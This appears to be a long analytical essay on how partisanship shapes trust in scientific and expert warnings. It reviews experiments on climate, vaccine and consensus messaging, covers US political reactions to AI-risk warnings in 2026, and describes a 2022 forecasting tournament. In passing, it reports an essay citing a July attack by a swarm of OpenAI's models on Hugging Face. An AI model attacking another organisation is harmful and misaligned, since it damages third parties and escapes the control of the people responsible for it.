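The gaps are very large, but the question may have inflated them. Participants who thought the book was wrong had no other place to say so, and some may have denied that the author was an expert just to express disagreement. They may also have treated the conclusion as evidence about the author's competence, as Maya and Tom did with the academy's warning.

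### A remedy that suits the listener

People may reject a warning because they dislike what they expect to follow from it. If conservatives doubt climate science because it usually comes with calls to restrict industry, they should be more receptive when scientists propose that industry build something instead. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this idea in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, with about 1,500 people each in the United States and England. The work later appeared in a journal as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015).

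Each participant saw one of three news stories. In the first, a scientific academy called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions. In the second, the same academy called for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to offset warming, such as machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The third story was about paying for traffic lights. All the participants then read the same alarming article, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, and that the world would face risks for well over 1,000 years even if emissions stopped today.

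Participants then judged how convincing the article was, whether its authors were biased and whether computer models could be relied on. The two cultural groups' judgments were closer after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the article about 0.17 standard deviations higher, and egalitarian communitarians about 0.20 lower. About half of the convergence therefore came from egalitarian communitarians, who usually accept climate science, becoming more skeptical of it.

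The groups were no closer together after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the one about traffic lights. But among Americans, the call for emission limits pushed them further apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unwelcome remedy divides people than that a welcome one unites them. Kahan and colleagues answer that real life has no equivalent of the traffic-light story, because people hear about climate science while others are arguing over what to do. That is a fair point about public debate, but the emission-limits and geoengineering stories also had different pictures. The first showed smokestacks and a "save the climate" banner, and the second showed new machines, so the images may have contributed to the difference in results.

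The remedy also had less effect than the paper's summary suggests. It changed how people judged one piece of evidence, but the gap between the groups in their concern about climate change didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. Concern was slightly higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights, although critics had worried that talk of geoengineering would make people complacent.

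### Political allies as advisers on shapes

A scientist's view on climate change is at least relevant to whether he understands the climate. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) instead used a task unrelated to politics. American participants had to decide whether colored shapes were "blaps", a category the researchers had made up. No rule separated blaps from other shapes, so participants could only guess.

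Between guesses about the shapes, participants answered political questions. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four "sources", which were described as earlier participants but were actually computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source was right on about 80% of the shapes and the other on about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Participants then judged new shapes. For each one, they chose which of two sources to consult and could then change their answer. The researchers had promised them a bonus for good performance.

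If participants had had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people completing it:

| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated competence, experiment 1 | Rated competence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, random | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
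| Opposed, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, random | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In the first experiment, participants were significantly more likely to choose the like-minded source, which was guessing, than the accurate source that disagreed with them about politics. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant, which weakens the finding without overturning it. In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded source as significantly more competent than the accurate one, so they seem to have misjudged who was good at the task rather than knowingly given up accuracy for a source who shared their politics.

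Participants had little evidence of each source's accuracy, however. Each participant saw a source judge only 20 shapes during the learning stage, so an accurate source got about 16 right and a guesser about 10, with political questions in between and three other sources to keep track of. Marks and colleagues also let people continue only if they could correctly say which sources were more similar to them, with no such test for accuracy, which selected people who had noticed the politics. More practice with the shapes might well have reduced the bias.

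Participants in the first experiment still gave weight to accuracy. They consulted the accurate political opponent less often than the like-minded guesser, but when the source they consulted disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time for the opponent and 57% for the guesser.

### A journal that endorsed a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Anyone who judges sources by their politics learned something new about the journal, but its scientific work had not changed.

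Zhang measured the effect of *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden in a preregistered experiment published in 2023. In July and August 2021, some participants read a summary of the endorsement, while others read about the journal's new website design, according to UnHerd (2023). Each group had about 2,000 people (Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023)).

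Reading about the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature* among Donald Trump's supporters and made them less likely to request the journal's articles about how well vaccines work. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, but by considerably less. Among Biden's supporters, Zhang found only small gains in trust, most of them not statistically significant. Zhang also found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

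Trump supporters may have been reasoning sensibly. An endorsement is some evidence that editors care about politics, and a reader could conclude that politics influences which papers they publish. Consistent with this, Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024) note in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* that the effects were larger among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate, and who therefore had the most to learn from the news. But readers who felt betrayed by a journal they had thought neutral would have reacted in the same way.

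The endorsement is little evidence of whether a particular vaccine works, so the loss of interest in vaccine articles was harmful even if the distrust was reasonable. An organization that wants both parties to believe its warnings about catastrophic risks must also decide whether to endorse candidates. This evidence suggests that an endorsement could lose it a good deal of trust among one party's supporters and gain it almost none among the other's.

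### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that shows followers which position their side holds. A voter who shares a senator's values but has no time to study a vaccine can use the cue as information, because she can reasonably guess that she would reach the senator's conclusion if she studied it herself. The cue can also work as a test of loyalty, by showing her what people like her are supposed to think. In both cases, a cue from the other party's leader should push her away from the position he endorses.

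In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. To compare cues with other kinds of message, they varied who endorsed a COVID-19 vaccine, whether people heard the CDC's recommendation, and how much factual information people received.

| Message | Effect on the share who intended to be vaccinated or supported the recommended mask rule | Difference by party |
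|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine (October 2020) | −9.2 points | Fell among Democrats, rose among strong Republicans |
| Anthony Fauci endorses a vaccine (October 2020) | +5.5 points | None detected |
| Biden endorses the vaccine (spring 2021) | −9.7 points | None clear |
| Barack Obama endorses the vaccine (spring 2021) | −10.9 points | None clear |
| CDC recommends masks only for the unvaccinated (June 2021) | +6.0 points | None detected |
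| CDC recommends masks for everyone (September 2021) | +1.5 points | None detected |

In October 2020, weeks before an election and before COVID-19 vaccines were available, Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to take one, as the theory of elite cues predicts. When participants heard that both Trump and Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, endorsed the vaccine, average willingness no longer fell and the division between the parties disappeared.

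The endorsements by Biden and Obama fit the theory badly, because they seem to have put off Democrats as well as Republicans. But by the spring of 2021, the researchers were asking only people who had not yet been vaccinated. Democrats in that group may have had little loyalty to the party, or may have wondered why a vaccine needed a president's help. Fauci's endorsement no longer raised intentions to get vaccinated that spring, but the change in sample makes it impossible to say whether he had lost influence.

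The results for the CDC fit poorly with a strong version of cultural cognition, because they suggest that a source can influence people who distrust it. Republicans' confidence in scientists was falling during this period, yet hearing the agency's recommendation influenced them about as much as it influenced Democrats. Factual messages about how contagious the virus was, or how well boosters worked, either raised intentions by similar amounts across the parties or did little for anyone. Baxter-King and colleagues call this "persuasion in parallel", meaning that the parties move in the same direction and stay about as far apart as before.

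The experiments measured what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't register their analyses in advance. Some of the tests could detect only fairly large differences between the parties. Only three of the five experiments on factual information could rule out a difference of more than ten points.

### Cues and corrections in 2026

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) used an unfamiliar vaccine, so participants had no party position to repeat. Some read basic information about the vaccine, some read misinformation, and others read misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced this belief only when it came from leaders of the participant's own party, and it worked about equally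 well for Democrats and Republicans.

The paper concludes that vaccine attitudes became partisan more because of what leaders said over the years than because one party handles information worse. The experiment directly supports the point about handling information, since both parties were about equally easy to mislead and to correct. The point about leaders is an inference about history, because the experiment shows that leaders can affect beliefs about a new vaccine but not how much they contributed to the division over existing ones. Every correction came from politicians, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a doctor could have corrected both parties at once, as Fauci's endorsement in 2020 suggests.

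Another 2026 experiment tested whether people follow the ordinary members of their party on nuclear power. About 1,630 Americans estimated what percentage of scientists, of their own party or of the other party supported expanding it, then saw a survey figure and estimated again. Learning that 65% of scientists were in favor raised estimates of scientists' support, although conservatives revised theirs less. Participants who saw the figure for their own party ended up with lower estimates of its support and less favorable views of nuclear power.

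The researchers describe this as resembling a backfire, but it could have a more ordinary explanation. A Democrat who guesses that 60% of Democrats favor nuclear power, and then learns that the true figure is lower, may like nuclear power a little less if she cares what other Democrats think. That would mean the cue had worked. Every group in the experiment saw a figure, so the results can't show whether any of the messages raised or lowered support compared with no message. The experiment is weak evidence against the influence of party, and it doesn't test the influence of leaders.

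### The dispute over consensus messages

If people accept as experts only those who agree with them, telling them that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the climate should have little effect. A skeptic could decide that the 97% aren't real experts, and might become more hostile. Supporters of consensus messages think that most people don't know how widely scientists agree, and will change their minds when they find out.

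van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, defend what they call the gateway belief model. In this model, a message first raises a person's estimate of the scientific consensus. The higher estimate then makes her more likely to believe that climate change is happening and human-caused, and to worry about it, and these beliefs in turn increase her support for action. In their original experiment with 1,104 Americans, the message raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 percentage points.

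Kahan reanalyzed the data and accepted the first step, that people learned from the message what scientists think, but not the rest. According to van der Linden and colleagues, he compared people's answers after seeing the message with the answers of people who had not seen it, and found no significant difference in personal belief, worry or support for action. Without such a difference, he argued, the message couldn't have worked through those beliefs.

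Van der Linden and colleagues reply that Kahan used the wrong comparison. They had asked everyone the same questions at the start and end of the experiment. People's opinions on climate change differ so much that a small shift is easier to see in each person's change than in final answers. By that measure, the message significantly increased worry and belief in human causes. They add that statisticians no longer require a detectable overall effect before testing for an indirect one. Effects were also hard to detect because only 115 people in the original experiment saw no consensus message, while 989 saw one.

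Van der Linden and colleagues also point to a repeat of the experiment with 6,301 people, which they had posted online in March 2016, before Kahan published his critique. The message raised estimates of the consensus by about 17 points, compared with less than one point in the control group. Belief that global warming is human-caused rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the control group. Kahan objected that even trivial effects become statistically significant in such a large sample, and van der Linden and colleagues told readers to look at the size of the effects.

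Both sides can point to the size of the effects. The message did change personal belief, and it takes seconds to read and costs almost nothing to send. But it moved estimates of the consensus by 16% of the length of the scale, and belief in human causes by only about 3%. The effect on that belief was 0.23 standard deviations, below the 0.3 to 0.6 that the researchers call moderate. The later steps of the model are also less well supported than the first, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not the change in each person's estimate. People who raised both their estimate and their worry may have differed in other ways from those who raised neither.

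Kahan's side has the weaker case on polarization. Van der Linden and colleagues cite several teams who found that consensus messages on climate change or vaccines worked across the political spectrum. One American experiment found that the message backfired among strong believers in free markets, but a larger study by some of the same researchers didn't reproduce the result. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message may backfire among a few people with extreme views, though not on average in any political group.

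Outside an experiment, people also hear claims that compete with a consensus message. The same researchers report that false claims about the science can cancel the message's effect, although warning people about such claims beforehand helps. This may be why the parties remain so far apart on climate change even though scientists have publicized their agreement for years. Van der Linden and colleagues also call the choice between the two theories a false dilemma, because people can learn from a consensus and still defend their group's position.

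### What a consensus teaches people about scientists

Orchinik and colleagues asked people about climate change and also about the scientists, whom the two sides had mostly left out. The 847 participants in their control group considered five hypothetical levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%. At each level, they rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how skilled the scientists were at finding the truth, and how biased they were, that is, how inclined to take a position regardless of the evidence.

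Each additional point of consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by an average of 0.24 points, or about 12 points over the whole range. It also made the scientists who agreed with the consensus seem both more skilled and more biased. These judgments are compatible, since scientists might agree so widely either because they know their subject or because they are all repeating the same thing.

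The researchers estimate that 45% of the message's effect on climate belief came through these judgments of the scientists, mainly of their skill. This estimate is uncertain, since the share was 40% in one further experiment and only 9% in another. Democrats and Republicans started with very different views of climate scientists but responded to a growing consensus in broadly similar ways, which supports van der Linden's position on polarization. However, about a quarter of participants believed in climate change less at 99% agreement among scientists than at 50%. Some may have answered carelessly, but changes in their view of the scientists' skill predicted these reversals, while party and other personal traits did not.

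Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, without saying how likely human-caused warming was. It raised ratings of climate scientists' skill by about 2 points out of 100 and belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points. A paragraph on how scientific institutions guard against bias probably raised ratings of skill too, but had no clear effect on climate belief. Neither paragraph did much to change how biased participants thought the scientists were. Such messages may therefore do little to reassure skeptics, who often doubt scientists' motives rather than their intelligence.

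### Motivated numeracy

To explain his survey results on science literacy, Kahan suggested that people who reason well are better at defending their group's beliefs. In a later experiment by Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, people seemed to use their skill with numbers for that purpose.

In one experiment, about 1,100 Americans saw a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others. It can look successful because more than twice as many users as non-users improved. People with good number skills were more likely to work out that the cream did harm.

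Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, so the correct answer now fit one party's views and contradicted the other's. Among people with poor number skills, those whose politics fit the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people with good number skills, the difference was about 45 points. The researchers concluded that skilled people accept their first impression if they like it and do the harder calculation only if they don't, which they called motivated numeracy.

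The result became famous, but it has not replicated well. Van der Linden and colleagues cite failed replications by Ballarini and Sloman in 2017, but acknowledge a dispute over whether the sample was suitable. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the idea with a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. This is stronger evidence against the claim, because a large random sample is less likely to miss a real effect or produce a misleading one.

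A failure to find motivated numeracy doesn't undermine the survey results, but it strengthens the other explanation for them, that educated people have a better idea of what their own side's leaders and experts think. If that explanation is right, better schooling in statistics wouldn't make voters worse at judging forecasts, although motivated numeracy implied it might.

### Accepting a source and being moved by it

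Political gaps were largest in experiments where people rated a source. In experiments that measured people's beliefs or intentions after a message, both parties usually moved in the same direction, with Trump's endorsement as the clearest exception. Asking people whom they trust is therefore a poor way to predict whom they will learn from, because a voter can refuse to call a scientist an expert and still become slightly more worried by what the scientist says.

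It is reasonably well established that people judge a source's competence partly by its conclusions and its politics. Zhang found that a source can also lose trust through a political act unrelated to its subject. The evidence that clever people are especially prone to judging sources this way is much weaker, and the evidence that an expert consensus usually widens the disagreement between the parties is weaker still.

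Consensus messages are also unusually well suited to climate and vaccines, because experts largely agree on both. Specialists and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so there is no consensus figure to report like the 97% for climate scientists. Voters then have to decide which group's opinion counts, and in the experiments politics had the most influence on that kind of decision.

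## Politicians' signals and experiments on the politics of AI

Party leaders took opposite sides on climate change and COVID-19, and their voters divided. On AI, the clearest signal so far came on September 14, 2026, when President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". How much this divides voters probably depends on whether he keeps saying it and whether other politicians repeat it.

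### The record in 2026

Democrats had no agreed position before then. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. In August, likely presidential candidates were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in AI development, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026).

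Early in September, Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison (Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*).

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's models on another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for more government oversight, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports.

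Trump answered two days later with six social media posts. He compared the fear of AI to the "Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026) and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Republicans who already reject climate science would easily recognize the comparison.

Trump attacked both the forecast and the people who made it. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. On its face, calling for such rules makes Amodei's warning more believable. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley reply that the biggest AI companies want rules that would protect their lead. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, argues that companies that are truly worried can slow down on their own. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and leaves most of the danger in place, so if it doesn't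 slow down, that is weak evidence that it isn't worried.

Many Republicans didn't follow Trump. On the day of the posts, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Steve Bannon, another Trump ally, joined Sanders in calling for more oversight (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

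House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was closer to Trump's. He rejected an emergency moratorium and warned Congress against rules it didn't yet understand, but he also wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet and agree on an approach to safety.

Most of the main proposals in Congress that month had sponsors from both parties. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and Basu describe these:

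| Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| John Thune (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require a "kill switch" that a person can operate |
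| Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Regulate AI comprehensively |

Leading Democrats began competing to show who took the warnings most seriously. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and kill switches, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia called for an international AI treaty (Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Progressives kept pressing for a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it "now" (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

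Republicans disagree about whether to limit AI at all. Democrats disagree about how strict the limits should be, and none of this reporting names one who opposes limits altogether. The nearest case is Senator John Fetterman, who joined his Republican colleague Dave McCormick in calling for a bipartisan assessment of the risks that would start from the "inevitability of the AI revolution" and the stakes of the race with China, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026). That starting point rules out a ban but not regulation.

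Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that one congresswoman renewed the call for a ban on artificial superintelligence after Democrats did well in the November midterm elections. Trump softened his position, telling CBS that the dangers of AI were manageable, that "I don't mind guardrails", and that he was open to working with Democrats on them, so long as regulation didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Republicans who followed Trump's cues would have heard in September that the risk was imaginary and in November that it was real but manageable.

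People who disagree about the risk from AI can also agree about an AI company. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the news site The Next Web, its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Voters couldn't tell from a signature alone whether the signer thought AI would kill everyone or found that fear absurd.

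### How the signals on climate developed

Politicians took about twenty years to divide over climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Doubts about climate policy were bipartisan too. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set no emissions limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

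Senator James Inhofe, a Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, suggested in 2003 that man-made global warming was the "greatest hoax" ever played on Americans. His party had not settled on that view, and in 2008 its presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed limiting emissions with tradable permits, as did Barack Obama. The parties split most clearly in 2009, when the House passed a bill to set such a limit by 219 votes to 212, with the support of only eight Republicans.

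Gallup had already found a 20-point partisan gap in views on the cause of global warming in 2001, two years before Inhofe's speech and eight before the House vote. Some of that gap may have come from the fight over the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions that Democrats had negotiated and President George W. Bush rejected in 2001. But the order of events doesn't support the simple account that leaders divided first and voters copied them. The gap kept growing as leaders' positions hardened, so leaders and voters could have been influencing each other.

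The "hoax" signal came much sooner on AI than on climate. Trump wrote his posts less than four years after the public began using ChatGPT, while Inhofe gave his speech 15 years after Bush's promise. The AI signal also came from the president, who reaches far more voters than a committee chairman does. But Trump softened it within two months, and Republicans in Congress are more openly divided about AI than they were about climate in 2009.

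That last comparison is slightly too favorable to the Republicans, because telling a reporter that they take a risk seriously is easier than voting against a president of their own party, and they have not yet had to make that choice in a vote on AI. Basu points out that any serious regulation would have to survive Trump's veto.

Republican and Democratic politicians disagreed about AI policy before Trump said anything about hoaxes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023, and found that Republican officials were significantly less supportive than Democrats of AI regulation in general, of rules to make AI systems safe and fair, and of audits for bias in hiring. These look like ordinary party differences over regulation, applied to a new subject. Quinnipiac measured its 21-point gap in strong concern about AI in March 2026, six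 months before Trump's posts, so the posts can't have caused it.

Democratic presidential candidates who campaign on the danger of AI could also divide voters, by giving Republicans a reason to see concern about AI as a Democratic cause. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats preparing to campaign more on the issue. If Republican sponsors drop off the joint bills over the next year, that will be a better sign of polarization than Trump's posts.

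### What happens when a politician talks about AI

Political parties in the United States, Germany and Italy had said little about AI by late 2024. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could win attention by taking up the issue. They surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024 (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy).

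The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, listed both kinds of effect and promised both kinds of policy. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

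Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and gave their reasons. They could also choose one of three petitions on the website Change.org, which matched the three statements, or decline to sign any. In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign something. The table gives the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with that group:

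| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

The statements changed opinions in the expected direction, but two of the three made people less willing to act. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic one. These drops came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effects on work. Perhaps hearing a confident or complicated argument made them feel they knew too little to sign.

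The pessimistic statement, the one most like a warning, raised demand for intervention more than either of the others and had no significant effect on willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues' summary that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is therefore too broad. The experiment doesn't show that a politician who wants voters to press for rules on AI should keep quiet.

They also conclude that the statements reduced polarization, meaning that people shifted from the optimistic and pessimistic petitions toward the balanced one. This doesn't establish that the partisan gap shrank, because voters could become more moderate on average while the two parties moved apart. The effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology, and the statements mostly affected people who had begun with the opposite view. The optimistic statement lowered the demand for intervention among pessimists,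 and the pessimistic statement raised worry about jobs mainly among optimists. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hearing an unwelcome statement hardened people's views, though people who already agreed with a statement also had less room to move toward it.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer detectably affected the policies people wanted. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website.

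The experiment has two larger gaps as evidence about AI catastrophe. It was about jobs, which people can observe within a few years, and the researchers varied the politician's message but not the politician's party. The effects might be quite different if a real party leader repeated the same claim for years while the other party's leader denied it.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Voters may be ready to divide over AI even if a single statement doesn't change their views. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about the economic effects of AI for a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Its preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, argues that the politics of AI will depend on whom people expect it to help and harm.

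They asked, for example, whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and how it would affect prices, wages and hiring. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into hidden groups by their pattern of answers.

Suppose a pollster asks people whether AI will help workers do their jobs and whether it will lower prices. Half the public are optimists, who say yes to each question 80% of the time. The other half are pessimists, who say yes 20% of the time. Overall, 50% of people say yes to each question. If the two answers were unrelated, 25% would say yes to both. The hidden groups raise this to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34%.

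The researcher sees only the answers and has to infer the groups from them. A computer searches for the group sizes and answer rates that make the observed combinations of answers most likely, assuming that answers are unrelated within each group. It then estimates which group each person belongs to. In this example, someone who said yes twice has a 94% probability (0.32 ÷ 0.34) of being an optimist, while someone who said yes once is equally likely to be in either group. Real studies need more than two questions, because many different sets of groups would explain the answers to two questions equally well.

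Borwein and colleagues divided people into four groups, which Magistro (2026) calls complementers, substituters, skeptics and uncertains in *Mapping the Mindsets*. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people predict, and uncertains don't know what to expect. The group people belonged to predicted which policies they wanted and how they voted. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and the preprint reports that these beliefs divide voters "along existing partisan lines".

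They may not do so neatly. According to Magistro, substituters were more likely to favor restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. In the United States, restricting immigration is mainly a Republican cause, while the other two policies are closer to Democratic ones. A politician could therefore seek substituters' votes from the left or the right, which may be why Sanders and Bannon sound alike on this subject.

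Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders, but one survey can't show that. The researchers ran it in November 2023, when party leaders had said little about AI for voters to adopt, so it seems at least as likely that people applied their existing views on business and jobs. The alignment of beliefs with party may also have changed since then, because Pew's polls found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023 but no longer so by 2025.

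Researchers using latent class analysis choose how many groups to look for and what to call them, and the method can divide people into types even if their opinions vary by small degrees. The four groups are a useful summary, but people don't knowingly belong to them.

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they explain AI's effects on firms, consumers and workers.

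### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomized the political identity of someone forecasting an AI catastrophe. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether politics affects trust in these forecasts. All participants would read the same forecast, say a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100, from a computer scientist with the same qualifications. Some would learn that the scientist supports Democrats, some would learn that the scientist supports Republicans, and the rest would learn nothing about the scientist's politics.

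Several studies come close to varying the apparent politics of a forecaster. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and found that it then persuaded them less. The source in that study is a chatbot, not a forecaster. In an experiment with 4,451 people, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) described deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then measured outcomes including support for a moratorium on AI. That experiment varied the party of the people misusing AI, not of the people warning about it.

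*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that instead varies which identity listeners have in mind. Participants first say what they expect from AI, and some then reflect on their membership of an economic or a cultural group. They all divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. With 600 to 800 participants, the study could reliably detect a difference in how the two kinds of people respond only if it was about half a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. It asks about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so we won't learn much about catastrophe from it either.

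The missing experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. Suppose Democrats were five percentage points more likely to believe a Democratic forecaster than a Republican one, and Republicans showed the same preference in reverse. A study would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this, far fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. If the preference were half as large, the study would need about 12,500.

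Researchers would need to measure belief, worry, support for policies and trust in the forecaster separately, and address Tappin and colleagues' objection that a forecaster's party can count as evidence. They could show half the participants the forecaster's past accuracy. If seeing this record reduced participants' preference for forecasters from their own side, they had probably been using party as a rough guide to reliability. If the preference stayed the same, loyalty would be a more likely explanation, though some participants might reasonably doubt that accuracy on short-range questions is much evidence of accuracy about 2100.

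## What the 2022 forecasting tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% figures, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament is also the best available test of whether accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy about 2100.

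In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that he and Tetlock planned the tournament after the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people claimed to have predicted the pandemic, but the two researchers could find no systematic record of past predictions about such risks. The figures people usually cited were the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

### Who took part

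The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but that can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe, according to the same write-up.

The institute recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and by asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. The organizers wanted the number of specialists in each risk to be roughly proportional to the number of questions about it, so about 30 AI specialists took part but only about ten nuclear specialists. The median of ten forecasts can shift a lot if two or three people change their minds.

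Neither group was a random sample, so differences in who chose to join could have raised or lowered the forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members take extinction risks unusually seriously. On the other hand, the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than most.

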